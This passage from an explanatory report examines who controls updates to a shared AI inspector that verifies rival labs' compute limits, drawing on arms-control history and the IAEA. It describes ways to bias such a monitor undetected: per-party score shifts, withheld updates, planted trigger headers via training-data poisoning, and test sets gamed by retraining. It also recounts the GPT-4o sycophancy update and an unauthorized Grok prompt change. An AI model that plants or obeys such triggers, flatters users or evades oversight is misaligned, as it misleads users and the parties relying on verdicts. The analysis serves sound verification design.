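# Control over updates to shared AI inspectors

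## What a shared AI inspector is and why it has to be updated

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that several parties, usually rivals, allow to examine their private records on condition that it reports only violations of rules they have all agreed to. The parties could be states under a treaty, or companies or laboratories under a private pact. The idea comes from verification, the part of arms control concerned with how parties to an agreement can be confident that the others are keeping it. Human inspectors do this work under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but they remember what they see, so governments and companies are reluctant to show them much. The operators of an AI inspector can, in principle, erase its memory after every case. But someone has to maintain the inspector, and a change to it can affect which party it reports.

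### Two laboratories and a compute limit

Suppose that two rival AI laboratories, A and B, agree that neither will use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a single model. (This limit and the figures that follow are invented.) Neither wants the other to read its training logs, which reveal its methods and plans. So they install one language model on a machine that both have checked, feed it both sets of logs, and let it output only "violation" or "no violation" for each laboratory. A and B are the inspected parties, and each output is a verdict.

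The arithmetic is simple. Operations used equal the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the seconds elapsed. With 20,000 chips, 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent use, a laboratory performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches the limit after about 145 days. Choosing the inputs takes judgement, such as whether two runs count as one if the second starts from the first one's result, or whether a nine-hour gap in the log means a crashed server or a hidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the general method compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders check it, and the data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run.

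A and B want the inspector because their other options are poor. Each could accept the other's word, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Each could demand to read the other's logs, but would then have to open its own. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a method from computer science in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, in a form that lets the other check that the right code ran on the right data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes much the same argument and adds that such proofs can work without disclosing a model's weights and data.

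For a simple calculation, cryptography alone can do this. In the textbook case, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. Training logs are harder, since they mix numbers with free text and each laboratory keeps them in its own format. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable language model as the trusted third party for such material. The participants agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the model must keep nothing from one case to the next. This approach gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, as the Google researchers concede, because correctness and privacy depend on how well the model and its surroundings behave rather than on mathematical proofs.

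### How much of this exists

Parts of a shared AI inspector already exist as a proof of concept. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read. The model answered questions about a document that only one party could see, named the categories that several parties' private lists had in common, and drew answers from a private database. A second component checked each answer for leaks and reworded those that revealed too much. However, their tests covered reading comprehension and retrieval, and inspecting a party that has spent months preparing its logs would be harder.

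Estimates of how close a shared AI inspector is vary. Scher and Thiergart describe what they call AI-powered zero-knowledge work, in which an AI takes in sensitive data and releases only a harmless result. They rated its feasibility as medium, estimated that it would take one to four years to develop from November 2024, and warned that the models would have to resist manipulation better. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly through a mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computation. The research organisation Forethought is more cautious. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that would go through all of one organisation's data, report to both sides only on agreed questions, and then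 delete the data, but classes this as technologically difficult because the useful versions need very high reliability.

Engineering work has concentrated on making sure that the records are genuine before the inspector judges them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to record a data centre's traffic and expressly leaves aside whether the declared workloads comply with any rule, which is the inspector's task. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* covers both recording and evaluation but separates them. Network taps capture evidence, and random samples of it are evaluated later in rooms with no outside connection.

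There is no sign that states use such an inspector with one another. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The incident mechanism had not started operating by mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 24 November a group of American, Chinese and other researchers set out three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments, and judged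 that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). The leading laboratories in both countries also do not now supply the information that even an incident channel would need (Lee and Hedlin, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*).

### The parts that can change

An update is any change that can alter the inspector's verdicts. By this definition, the inspector that A and B share has six parts that can be updated, and the model is only one of them.

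| Part | What it does for A and B | An example of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Determine how the model interprets a log entry | Retraining on a log format that B has just adopted |
| Written rules and prompts | Tell the model what counts towards the limit | A new sentence that includes the cost of generating artificial training data |
| Alarm level | Sets how strong the evidence must be for a "violation" | A cut in the required confidence from 95 to 80 per cent |
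| Reference lists | Hold the speed of each chip type and the data centres each side has declared | An entry for a new chip |
| Host software and hardware | Feed in the logs, block any output except the two allowed, prove which version is running | A security patch or a replacement processor |
| Test set | Holds sample logs with known answers, which a new version must get right before it goes into use | Removal of samples that the new version gets wrong |

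The test set determines which version of the inspector is used on real logs, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't used on them itself. The updater is whoever in practice writes, approves or installs updates, and may be a different person or body for each row of the table.

### Why A and B cannot simply freeze it

There are good reasons to freeze the inspector. A and B would examine it once, satisfy themselves that it favours neither of them, and lock it. They would then never have to trust anyone to update it. Shumailov and colleagues lean towards this approach for the model itself. They want it to be unable to modify its own state, so that it cannot learn from the data it handles. Some inspection rules also last. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which date from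 1997, largely still hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, and conclude that inspection protocols would need continuous revision. A five-year agreement would therefore span two to ten cycles. Lee and Hedlin, citing Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, report that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, about one every six days. Most releases would require no change to the inspector, so the cycle estimate is the better guide to how often A and B would have to act.

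A shared inspector has to be updated partly because the systems it inspects change. Scher and Thiergart say that many of their mechanisms are somewhat specific to today's language models and to pre-training, the long first phase of training on which compute limits concentrate, and may need adjusting for other kinds of system. Developers may spread a training run over many small sites. They may also move their effort to later phases of training or to the computation a model performs in use. An inspector that counted pre-training operations and had not been updated would then keep returning "no violation", which would be accurate but useless because it would miss the work that had moved elsewhere.

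Evasion is the worse problem, and the inspector's openness makes it easier. To verify that the machine runs the agreed model, A and B both need to know that model completely. Shumailov and colleagues note that running it in today's secure hardware in effect restricts the choice to models with public weights. They also note that anyone with the weights can search offline for inputs that fool the model. B could run a private copy and try altered logs on it until one passed. If the inspector were never updated, that log format would work for the life of the agreement. Regular retraining at least forces B to start again. Keeping the weights secret would hamper B's search, but A and B would have to trust whoever keeps them.

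Faults also make updates necessary. A wrong chip speed in a reference list could cause the inspector to accuse an honest laboratory wrongly, month after month. Secure hardware has weaknesses such as side channels, which leak information through timing or similar traces even when the code is sound, and an operator who learns of one has to patch it. The agreement may change too. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, so A and B may want to lower the limit, or they may admit a third laboratory whose chips are new to the inspector. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a blueprint for software that checks AI systems against regulation, makes a related point about data, which must reflect the current state of the system under inspection. Otherwise the software will both flag compliant systems and clear noncompliant ones.

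A and B can still keep some parts of the inspector fixed. The restriction to two outputs never has to change. Narrowing the inspector's task also makes updates rarer, though it doesn't remove the need for them. For example, an inspector that only adds up chip-hours will need fewer updates than one that has to judge what a run was for.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

If the inspector must change, A and B need a way to tell approved changes from others, and three tools from cryptography provide most of what they need. One is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so two people whose hashes match can be sure they hold the same file.

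A key is a very large number that controls a cryptographic operation. Signing uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key.

A digital signature is a value that a key owner computes from a file's hash using the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly this file. A valid signature does not show that the file is good or that the owner signed willingly.

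Secure hardware combines the three in what engineers call remote attestation. In the scheme that Duddu and He use, the checking party sends a fresh random number, the nonce, and the chip returns

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce),

signed with a private key held inside the chip. If the signature checks out and the hash matches the agreed one, then the agreed code is running now; the nonce rules out the replay of an old answer. When A and B approve a new version, the hash changes, and they must replace the value they compare against. In many designs the machine also refuses any version that lacks a signature from a particular key. Unless the design demands several signatures, whoever holds that key can install a new inspector.

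### Who has inspected whom

States have decided many times whose inspectors to trust. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms-control agreements, which teams at an April 2026 workshop used to look for lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three models of inspection. In party-on-party inspection, states inspect each other. In agreement-established inspection, the treaty creates a new body to carry out inspections, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In delegated inspection, states use an existing organisation's inspectors.

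*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also gives 31 agreements, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 for the same 99 mechanisms. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties verify each other. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent have the parties verify each other, 26 per cent use a body created by the treaty and 21 per cent use an outside body, which works out at 20, 10 and 8 mechanisms. These figures count what negotiators provided for and don't measure how well it worked.

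An inspector shared by A and B would therefore be unusual. Two rivals inspecting each other have nearly always sent their own people. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. Each government trained and instructed its own team, and neither could retrain the other's. A shared inspector falls under one of the other two models, depending on whether A and B set up a joint body to run it or hire an existing institute. Under both models, a change made in one place could alter what the inspector finds for both sides, which was not possible under the Votkinsk arrangement.

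Rivals may accept that for the sake of a credible accusation. Institutional bodies account for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but they conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are triggered by a suspicion. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Andersson Sundén and colleagues' argument that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The need for access, however, favours bilateral verification. Wan and colleagues scored treaties for the intensity of their verification and found the highest marks in bilateral agreements between equals, with START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, first at 58.69 out of 100. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be harder to justify than access to missiles. An AI inspector that reads everything but reports only one word is an attempt to get that depth of access without the intrusion.

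### Formal and de facto authority

Formal authority is power that a founding text grants. De facto authority comes from holding a position that others cannot do without. Suppose the agreement between A and B gives formal authority over updates to a joint board, which must approve every new version and on which each party has one vote. Suppose also that only one contractor understands the training process and can deliver a corrected version within weeks. The board can reject the contractor's version but cannot write its own, and the faulty version stays in use while the board argues. The contractor therefore has de facto authority over much of what the inspector becomes, although it has no vote.

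Formal authority can also exist without practical authority. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not used their right to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. No state was willing to accept the political consequences of invoking that right.

The manufacturer of the inspector's chips has de facto authority over the inspector. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts this manufacturer, Intel or Nvidia for example, and accepts any attestation signed with its key. A manufacturer that signed a false attestation could make an altered inspector pass for the approved one. The manufacturer will have this power for as long as A and B use its chips, whatever voting rules they adopt for their joint board.

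## How an update can change who is found in violation

A seat on the joint board or a key inside a chip gives its holder power only because a change to the inspector can change its verdicts. Writing the inspector as a function makes it easier to see how. For each file (the records of one case, such as a single training job) the inspector computes a score, and a higher score means that the file looks more like a violation. The verdict comes from comparing the score with the alarm level:

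verdict = "violation" if s(x; w, r) > t, otherwise "no violation".

Here x is the file, w is the model's weights, r is the written rules and reference lists, and t is the alarm level. The inspected party controls only x, while anyone who can change w, r or t can change the verdict on an unchanged file. The host software is outside the formula, but it delivers x and passes on the verdict, so changing it can have the same effect.

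### Accusing, clearing and withholding

An updater can use the reference list to accuse a laboratory falsely. Suppose laboratory B uses the chips from the earlier example to train a model for 120 days. This takes about 8.3 × 10^25 operations, which is within the limit of 10^26. If an update then lists B's chip as 25 per cent faster than it is, the inspector will calculate about 1.04 × 10^26 operations and report a violation.

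The updater can also make the inspector clear a violator. If the same entry is 25 per cent too low, B can train for 190 days and use about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but the inspector will count just under 10^26. A wrongful clearance would probably last longer than a wrongful accusation, because B will protest a false accusation but has no reason to protest a false clearance, and A can't see the file.

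An updater can cause a party to be found in violation by withholding updates, because the files that the inspector reads change over time. Suppose B adopts a new log format and the updater doesn't retrain the model to read it. Under compute accounting, logs that the inspector can't read leave B with unexplained chip-hours. The inspector can only output "violation" or "no violation", and returning "no violation" for unreadable logs would be an obvious loophole, so it will probably find B in violation. The updater can do this without refusing B an update, by retraining for A's new format in March and for B's in September.

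### Moving the alarm level

Suppose the scores of compliant files follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores above 3 trigger an alarm, there will be about 135 false alarms per 100,000 compliant files. Lowering the alarm level to 2.5 raises that number to about 621, or 4.6 times as many.

There can be a good reason to do it. Suppose further that the scores of files that do contain a violation have the same spread around a mean of 4. The alarm level then trades one kind of error for the other:

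| Alarm level | False alarms per 100,000 compliant files | Violations missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 23 | 31 |
| 3.0 | 135 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 620 | 7 |

The right row depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to accuse an honest laboratory, which no technical argument can settle. An updater who sets the alarm level decides this for everyone.

Lowering the alarm level for all files at least affects both laboratories alike. Suppose instead that the updater leaves it at 3 but retrains the model so that files in B's log format score half a point higher. A compliant file from B now sets off the alarm if its old score was above 2.5, so B's false alarm rate rises to 620 per 100,000 while A's stays at 135. If each laboratory submits 50,000 files a year, B can expect about 310 false alarms and A about 68.

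The written rules and the agreed alarm level have not changed. Yet anyone who reads the yearly totals will see B recorded with more than four times as many violations as A. B knows that the extra alarms are false, but to prove it B would have to open the files that it joined the scheme to protect. Readers also could not tell from the totals whether anyone intended the shift, which could happen by accident if, for example, most of the retraining examples came from A.

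Real scores won't follow a normal curve exactly, and the fit is usually worst in the far tail, where the alarms are. The actual counts would therefore differ, but a shift in the scores of one party's files would have the same kind of effect.

### Why acceptance tests miss targeted changes

The obvious safeguard is an acceptance test. Before a new version goes into use, A and B run it and the old version on the same sample files and examine every verdict that differs. If an update flips a share p of all verdicts, a test of n randomly chosen files misses every flip with probability

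(1 − p)^n.

A general cut in the alarm level from 3 to 2.5 flips about 49 of every 10,000 verdicts on compliant files, and a test of 1,000 such files has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing it. The same test has a 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent, chance of missing a targeted update that flips 1 verdict in 10,000. To catch that update with 95 per cent probability, A and B need to test ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000, files. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent detection takes 3/p files, where p is the share of verdicts flipped. If the two laboratories submit 100,000 files a year, the targeted update flips about ten verdicts, and a single flipped verdict on a laboratory's largest training run could be enough to do harm.

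Even a test on 30,000 files may not show whether an update contains planted changes, because honest updates change verdicts too. If honest retraining changes 1 verdict in 500, the test finds about 60 honest changes and 3 planted ones. Someone then has to review all of them, and the updater can defend each as a correction.

A test needs far fewer files if it targets the type of file on which verdicts flip. If all the flips fall on a type that makes up 1 per cent of the total, and 1 in 100 files of that type flips, testing about 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change. B can do this to some extent by testing its own files separately. But the updater chooses the type, and can choose one that the tests don't cover. If the change responds only to a certain string of characters in a log header, and no test file contains that string, the test won't detect the change, however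 many files it uses. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible amount of testing can find some triggers of this kind. An updater who has seen the test set can also retrain until the new version passes.

### Two updates that went wrong in public

Developers have already released updates with effects that their own checks missed. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

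The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because the results were good. It didn't announce the change beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

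Three weeks later, a much smaller change altered Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) quotes an xAI statement that someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on the social network X, without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

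No retraining was involved; only r in the formula had changed. xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). This time it promised further checks, which IT-Online listed, and began publishing Grok's prompts for anyone to review. Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that xAI did not disclose what had happened to the people responsible.

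In both cases the errors lasted only hours or days because a great many people could read the answers and see that they were odd. Users of a shared inspector would have much less to go on, because a wrong "violation" looks exactly like a right one. OpenAI's case also shows that acceptance tests can miss a change even when the company has no wish to hide it from itself. Its tests missed the change because they measured other things.

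### Planting a trigger through training data

Whoever supplies the examples used to retrain an inspector has some influence over the result, even if someone else controls the update. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many bad examples it takes to poison a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

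The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). The amount of training text was proportional to the model's size, except in some extra runs that gave the two smallest models half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the text. Each planted document contained a passage from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce nonsense. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

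The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

The experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, matter more for a shared inspector because most updates to its weights would probably take this form. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with public weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Success again depended on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally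 without the trigger, even when given a similar phrase, so a tester who came close to guessing the trigger would have found nothing.

Suppose B changes its log format and hands over several thousand sample logs for retraining. If a few hundred of them contain an unusual header and carry the label "no violation", B may later be able to clear itself by putting that header in its logs. B would in effect be an updater, although the agreement gives it no such role.

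How far the result carries over to AI inspectors is uncertain. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers planted at the start survive the later training that developers give a model before release, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. One study found that triggers that make a model produce gibberish do survive, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models are more likely to keep their triggers, but those triggers were planted after the initial training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also simpler than misjudging one kind of log. The figure of 250 is one team's measurement, for simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

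### Can a vendor change a model it has delivered?

Two American courts considered this question in 2026. The US Department of Defense had been using a version of Anthropic's language model Claude made for national security work. Anthropic refused to drop its usage policy's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March the Department designated the company a supply chain risk. It argued in an internal memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. In a court filing that month, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Department extended the concern to changes made "either before or during" operations.

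The claim about changes during operations did not hold up. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government had backed away from it and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence. A deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see what the Department types into it. Nobody can patch the model as software makers patch a program, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The company had told an appeals court much the same in April, when it denied having any kind of "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

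That leaves changes made before delivery. On 25 September, in a parallel case under a different statute, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on Anthropic's being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On that reasoning, the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system that depended on Claude might fail to engage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its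 products.

The dispute isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely based on the court's past reversals.

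Whatever the legal outcome, the technical evidence indicates that the vendor's influence comes through training the next version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the government never explained why the Department's own tests would fail to find hidden biases in that version. One possible explanation is that a test on ordinary prompts can easily miss a rare, targeted change. But this would apply to any vendor, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

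A and B would have less protection than the Department had. As a single customer, the Department tested new versions for its own purposes and decided by itself whether to install them. Two rivals that share an inspector have to agree on how to test a new version and whether to install it, and a version that passes A's tests may harm B.

### When control over updates becomes power

Being able to change an inspector can bring power over the parties it inspects. How much, if any, depends mainly on four conditions.

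1. Verdicts carry near-automatic consequences. If a "violation" triggers sanctions without any further decision, whoever changes the verdict also decides on the sanctions. If it leads only to a visit from human inspectors, a false alarm costs B some time and embarrassment, and the visitors can correct it.

2. Changes are hard to see. B can contest a new sentence in the written rules if it knows about it. It can hardly contest a shift of half a point in the scores of its own files if the only sign is a rise in alarms that everyone else takes for violations.

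3. One body controls the changes. Anthropic trained the model but couldn't install it, and the Department could install it but couldn't train it. Either could stop a new version. An updater who writes, tests and installs new versions faces no such check.

4. Exit is costly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, yet the Department gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic described Claude in its complaint as reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems. A party to a treaty may find it harder still to leave, because a state that walks out just after a "violation" looks guilty.

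All four conditions are matters of degree, and each removes one way an inspected party could undo a bad update, whether by appealing, exposing it, blocking it or leaving. An updater is therefore much weaker if even one condition is missing. The conditions also affect one another. For example, a party that can leave easily can insist on seeing every change before it takes effect, while one that can't leave has to accept whatever the updater chooses to disclose.

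## Rereading the rules: the IAEA Secretariat and the State-level concept

In the formula for a verdict, r stands for the written rules and reference lists. An updater can change the effect of r without editing it, by deciding that the agreed words cover more, or less, than the parties had assumed. Interpretive authority is the power to decide what an agreed rule means when someone applies it. States have been arguing since 2012 about who holds this authority at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Agency's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, a task known as safeguards.

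### Who decides at the Agency

Every member state has a vote in the IAEA's General Conference, which meets once a year and passes resolutions. The Board of Governors has 35 member states and decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, under a Director General.

Under the Agency's Statute, the Director General and the staff may not seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Director General is subject to the Board's control, so governments can direct the staff together through the Board, though not individually. The rules don't bar former government employees from joining the staff, which later became a grievance. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, writes that Russian diplomats knew how much senior staff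 from US government laboratories and agencies had guided the development of safeguards.

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. By August 2020, 176 states had done so. All these agreements follow one model, which a Board committee open to every member negotiated in 1970 and 1971.

*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, describes how the Secretariat reaches its yearly conclusion about each state. A group of staff assigned to the state weighs all the available information and writes a report. A division director must approve the findings, a committee then makes recommendations, and the Director General reports the conclusions to the Board. For 2018, the Secretariat concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 70 of the 174 states where it applied comprehensive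 agreements, and it drew narrower conclusions for the rest.

If a state disagrees with the Agency about what its agreement means, it can ask the Board to consider the question, and if talks fail, either side can go to arbitration. But no tribunal can review the most serious finding, a vote by the Board's member governments that the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no material. In everyday work, the Secretariat has to interpret the agreement first because it plans the inspections.

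### What "all" covers

Paragraph 2 of the model agreement gives the Agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. On a narrow reading, inspectors check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the material a state has declared is where it should be. On a broad reading, they must also check that the declaration is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. For laboratories A and B, an inspector would add up the chip-hours in the logs it receives under the narrow reading, and would also look for data centres missing from the declared list under the broad one.

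For about twenty years the Agency worked largely on the narrow reading. Inspectors went from facility to facility, and the Secretariat measured their work by four numbers: the amount of missing material they had to be able to detect, the time they had to detect it, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

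Rockwood's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the fullest account of what followed. She is not a neutral witness, because she worked in the Agency's legal office from 1985 until 2013 and was responsible there for interpreting safeguards agreements. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to ensure that all material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. A year later, with the model agreement still unamended, the Secretariat found an anomaly in North Korea's first declaration, and the Board called access to further information and to two undeclared sites "essential and urgent".

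Russia later led the opposition, but Rockwood writes that it had supported all of the early efforts to strengthen safeguards. Russia had a seat on the Board, which adopted the North Korean resolution of February 1993 without a vote, so Russia at least did not force one. The Board discussed the matter in closed session, and the Agency had not released the records when Rockwood wrote, so what the Russian delegate argued is not publicly known.

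At the end of 1993 the Secretariat, at the Board's request, began a reform known as Programme 93+2. It judged that some of the possible measures needed no new legal authority, the most important being to assess each state as a whole instead of each facility separately. Others, chiefly wider access to places and information, needed a new legal instrument and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states are free to sign or not. The Secretariat thus made the initial judgement about how far the existing agreements extended.

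Hibbs and colleagues give an example of judging a state as a whole. Suppose a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, turn it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract plutonium from them at another secret site. Inspectors can watch for the first and third steps with the old methods, because both happen at declared facilities. To detect the other two, the Secretariat has to look for signs of sites it doesn't know about, for example by taking environmental samples at research centres or studying what the state's scientists are working on.

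### A label, a challenge and two reports

The reform was also meant to save effort. Once the Secretariat had concluded that a state had declared everything, it could inspect that state less. A power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium, for example, might get one inspection a year instead of four. The Secretariat set out this system in 2002, and at first it covered only states that had satisfied the Secretariat on every point. In its report on 2004, issued in 2005, the Secretariat called the system the "State-level concept" and announced that it would extend it to every state with a comprehensive agreement, including those that had not accepted the Additional Protocol.

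Nobody seriously objected until 2012. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, reports that Russia attacked the plan at the Board's June meeting, shocking some of those present. At the General Conference in September, Russia argued that the concept should go to the Board for approval. The Conference asked the Director General for a report.

The 11-page report came in August 2013 and was the first detailed description of a practice that the Secretariat had mentioned every year since 2005. The Secretariat asked the Board only to take note of it, and the Board did so after the Director General promised a longer document. The supplementary document followed in August 2014 and included assurances that the concept created no new rights or obligations for the Agency or the states.

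In diplomatic usage, to take note of a document is to acknowledge that one has received it, without approving or disapproving. How the Board endorsed the rereading of the agreements changed over the years:

| Date | What was before the Board | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | The Agency's right to cover all material in peaceful activities | Reaffirmed it in a chairman's summary |
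| February 1993 | Demand to verify that North Korea's declaration was complete | Adopted a resolution without a vote |
| Early 1995 | Principle that safeguards should verify correctness and completeness | Approved the chairman's summing-up |
| May 1997 | Model Additional Protocol | Approved it |
| 2002 | Framework for inspecting some states less | Took note |
| September 2013 | First detailed description of the State-level concept | Took note |
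| September 2014 | Supplementary document | Took note |

Even the Agency was not consistent about the difference. The title of a background page on its website about the 2002 framework refers to the Board's "approval".

At the September 2014 General Conference, delegates tried to agree on a resolution stating what the Secretariat had promised. According to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Russia wanted a new report for the Board's "consideration and action" within a year, with an "objective and exhaustive" list of the factors that the Secretariat could use to treat states differently. It also wanted the Secretariat to be ready to defend, in open Board discussion, the information behind any suspicion of undeclared activities in a state without the Additional Protocol. Brazil proposed listing the assurances one by one. Argentina and Belarus found the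 Russian proposals helpful. Australia, Spain and the United States rejected anything that went beyond the supplementary document, and the British delegate thought a list would be repetitive and controversial.

The Conference's resolution welcomed continued dialogue and periodic update reports. Another resolution, in 2015, called for the Secretariat to keep strictly to existing agreements and to consult each state about its own inspection plan. The Secretariat carried on with the State-level concept, which Russia has never accepted. In his 2025 *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's delegate was still asking for a report for the Board to approve. In May 2026, in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, he told the treaty's review conference that until the Board has such a report, the practice "remains merely an experiment" by the Secretariat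 and interested states.

### The case for the Secretariat

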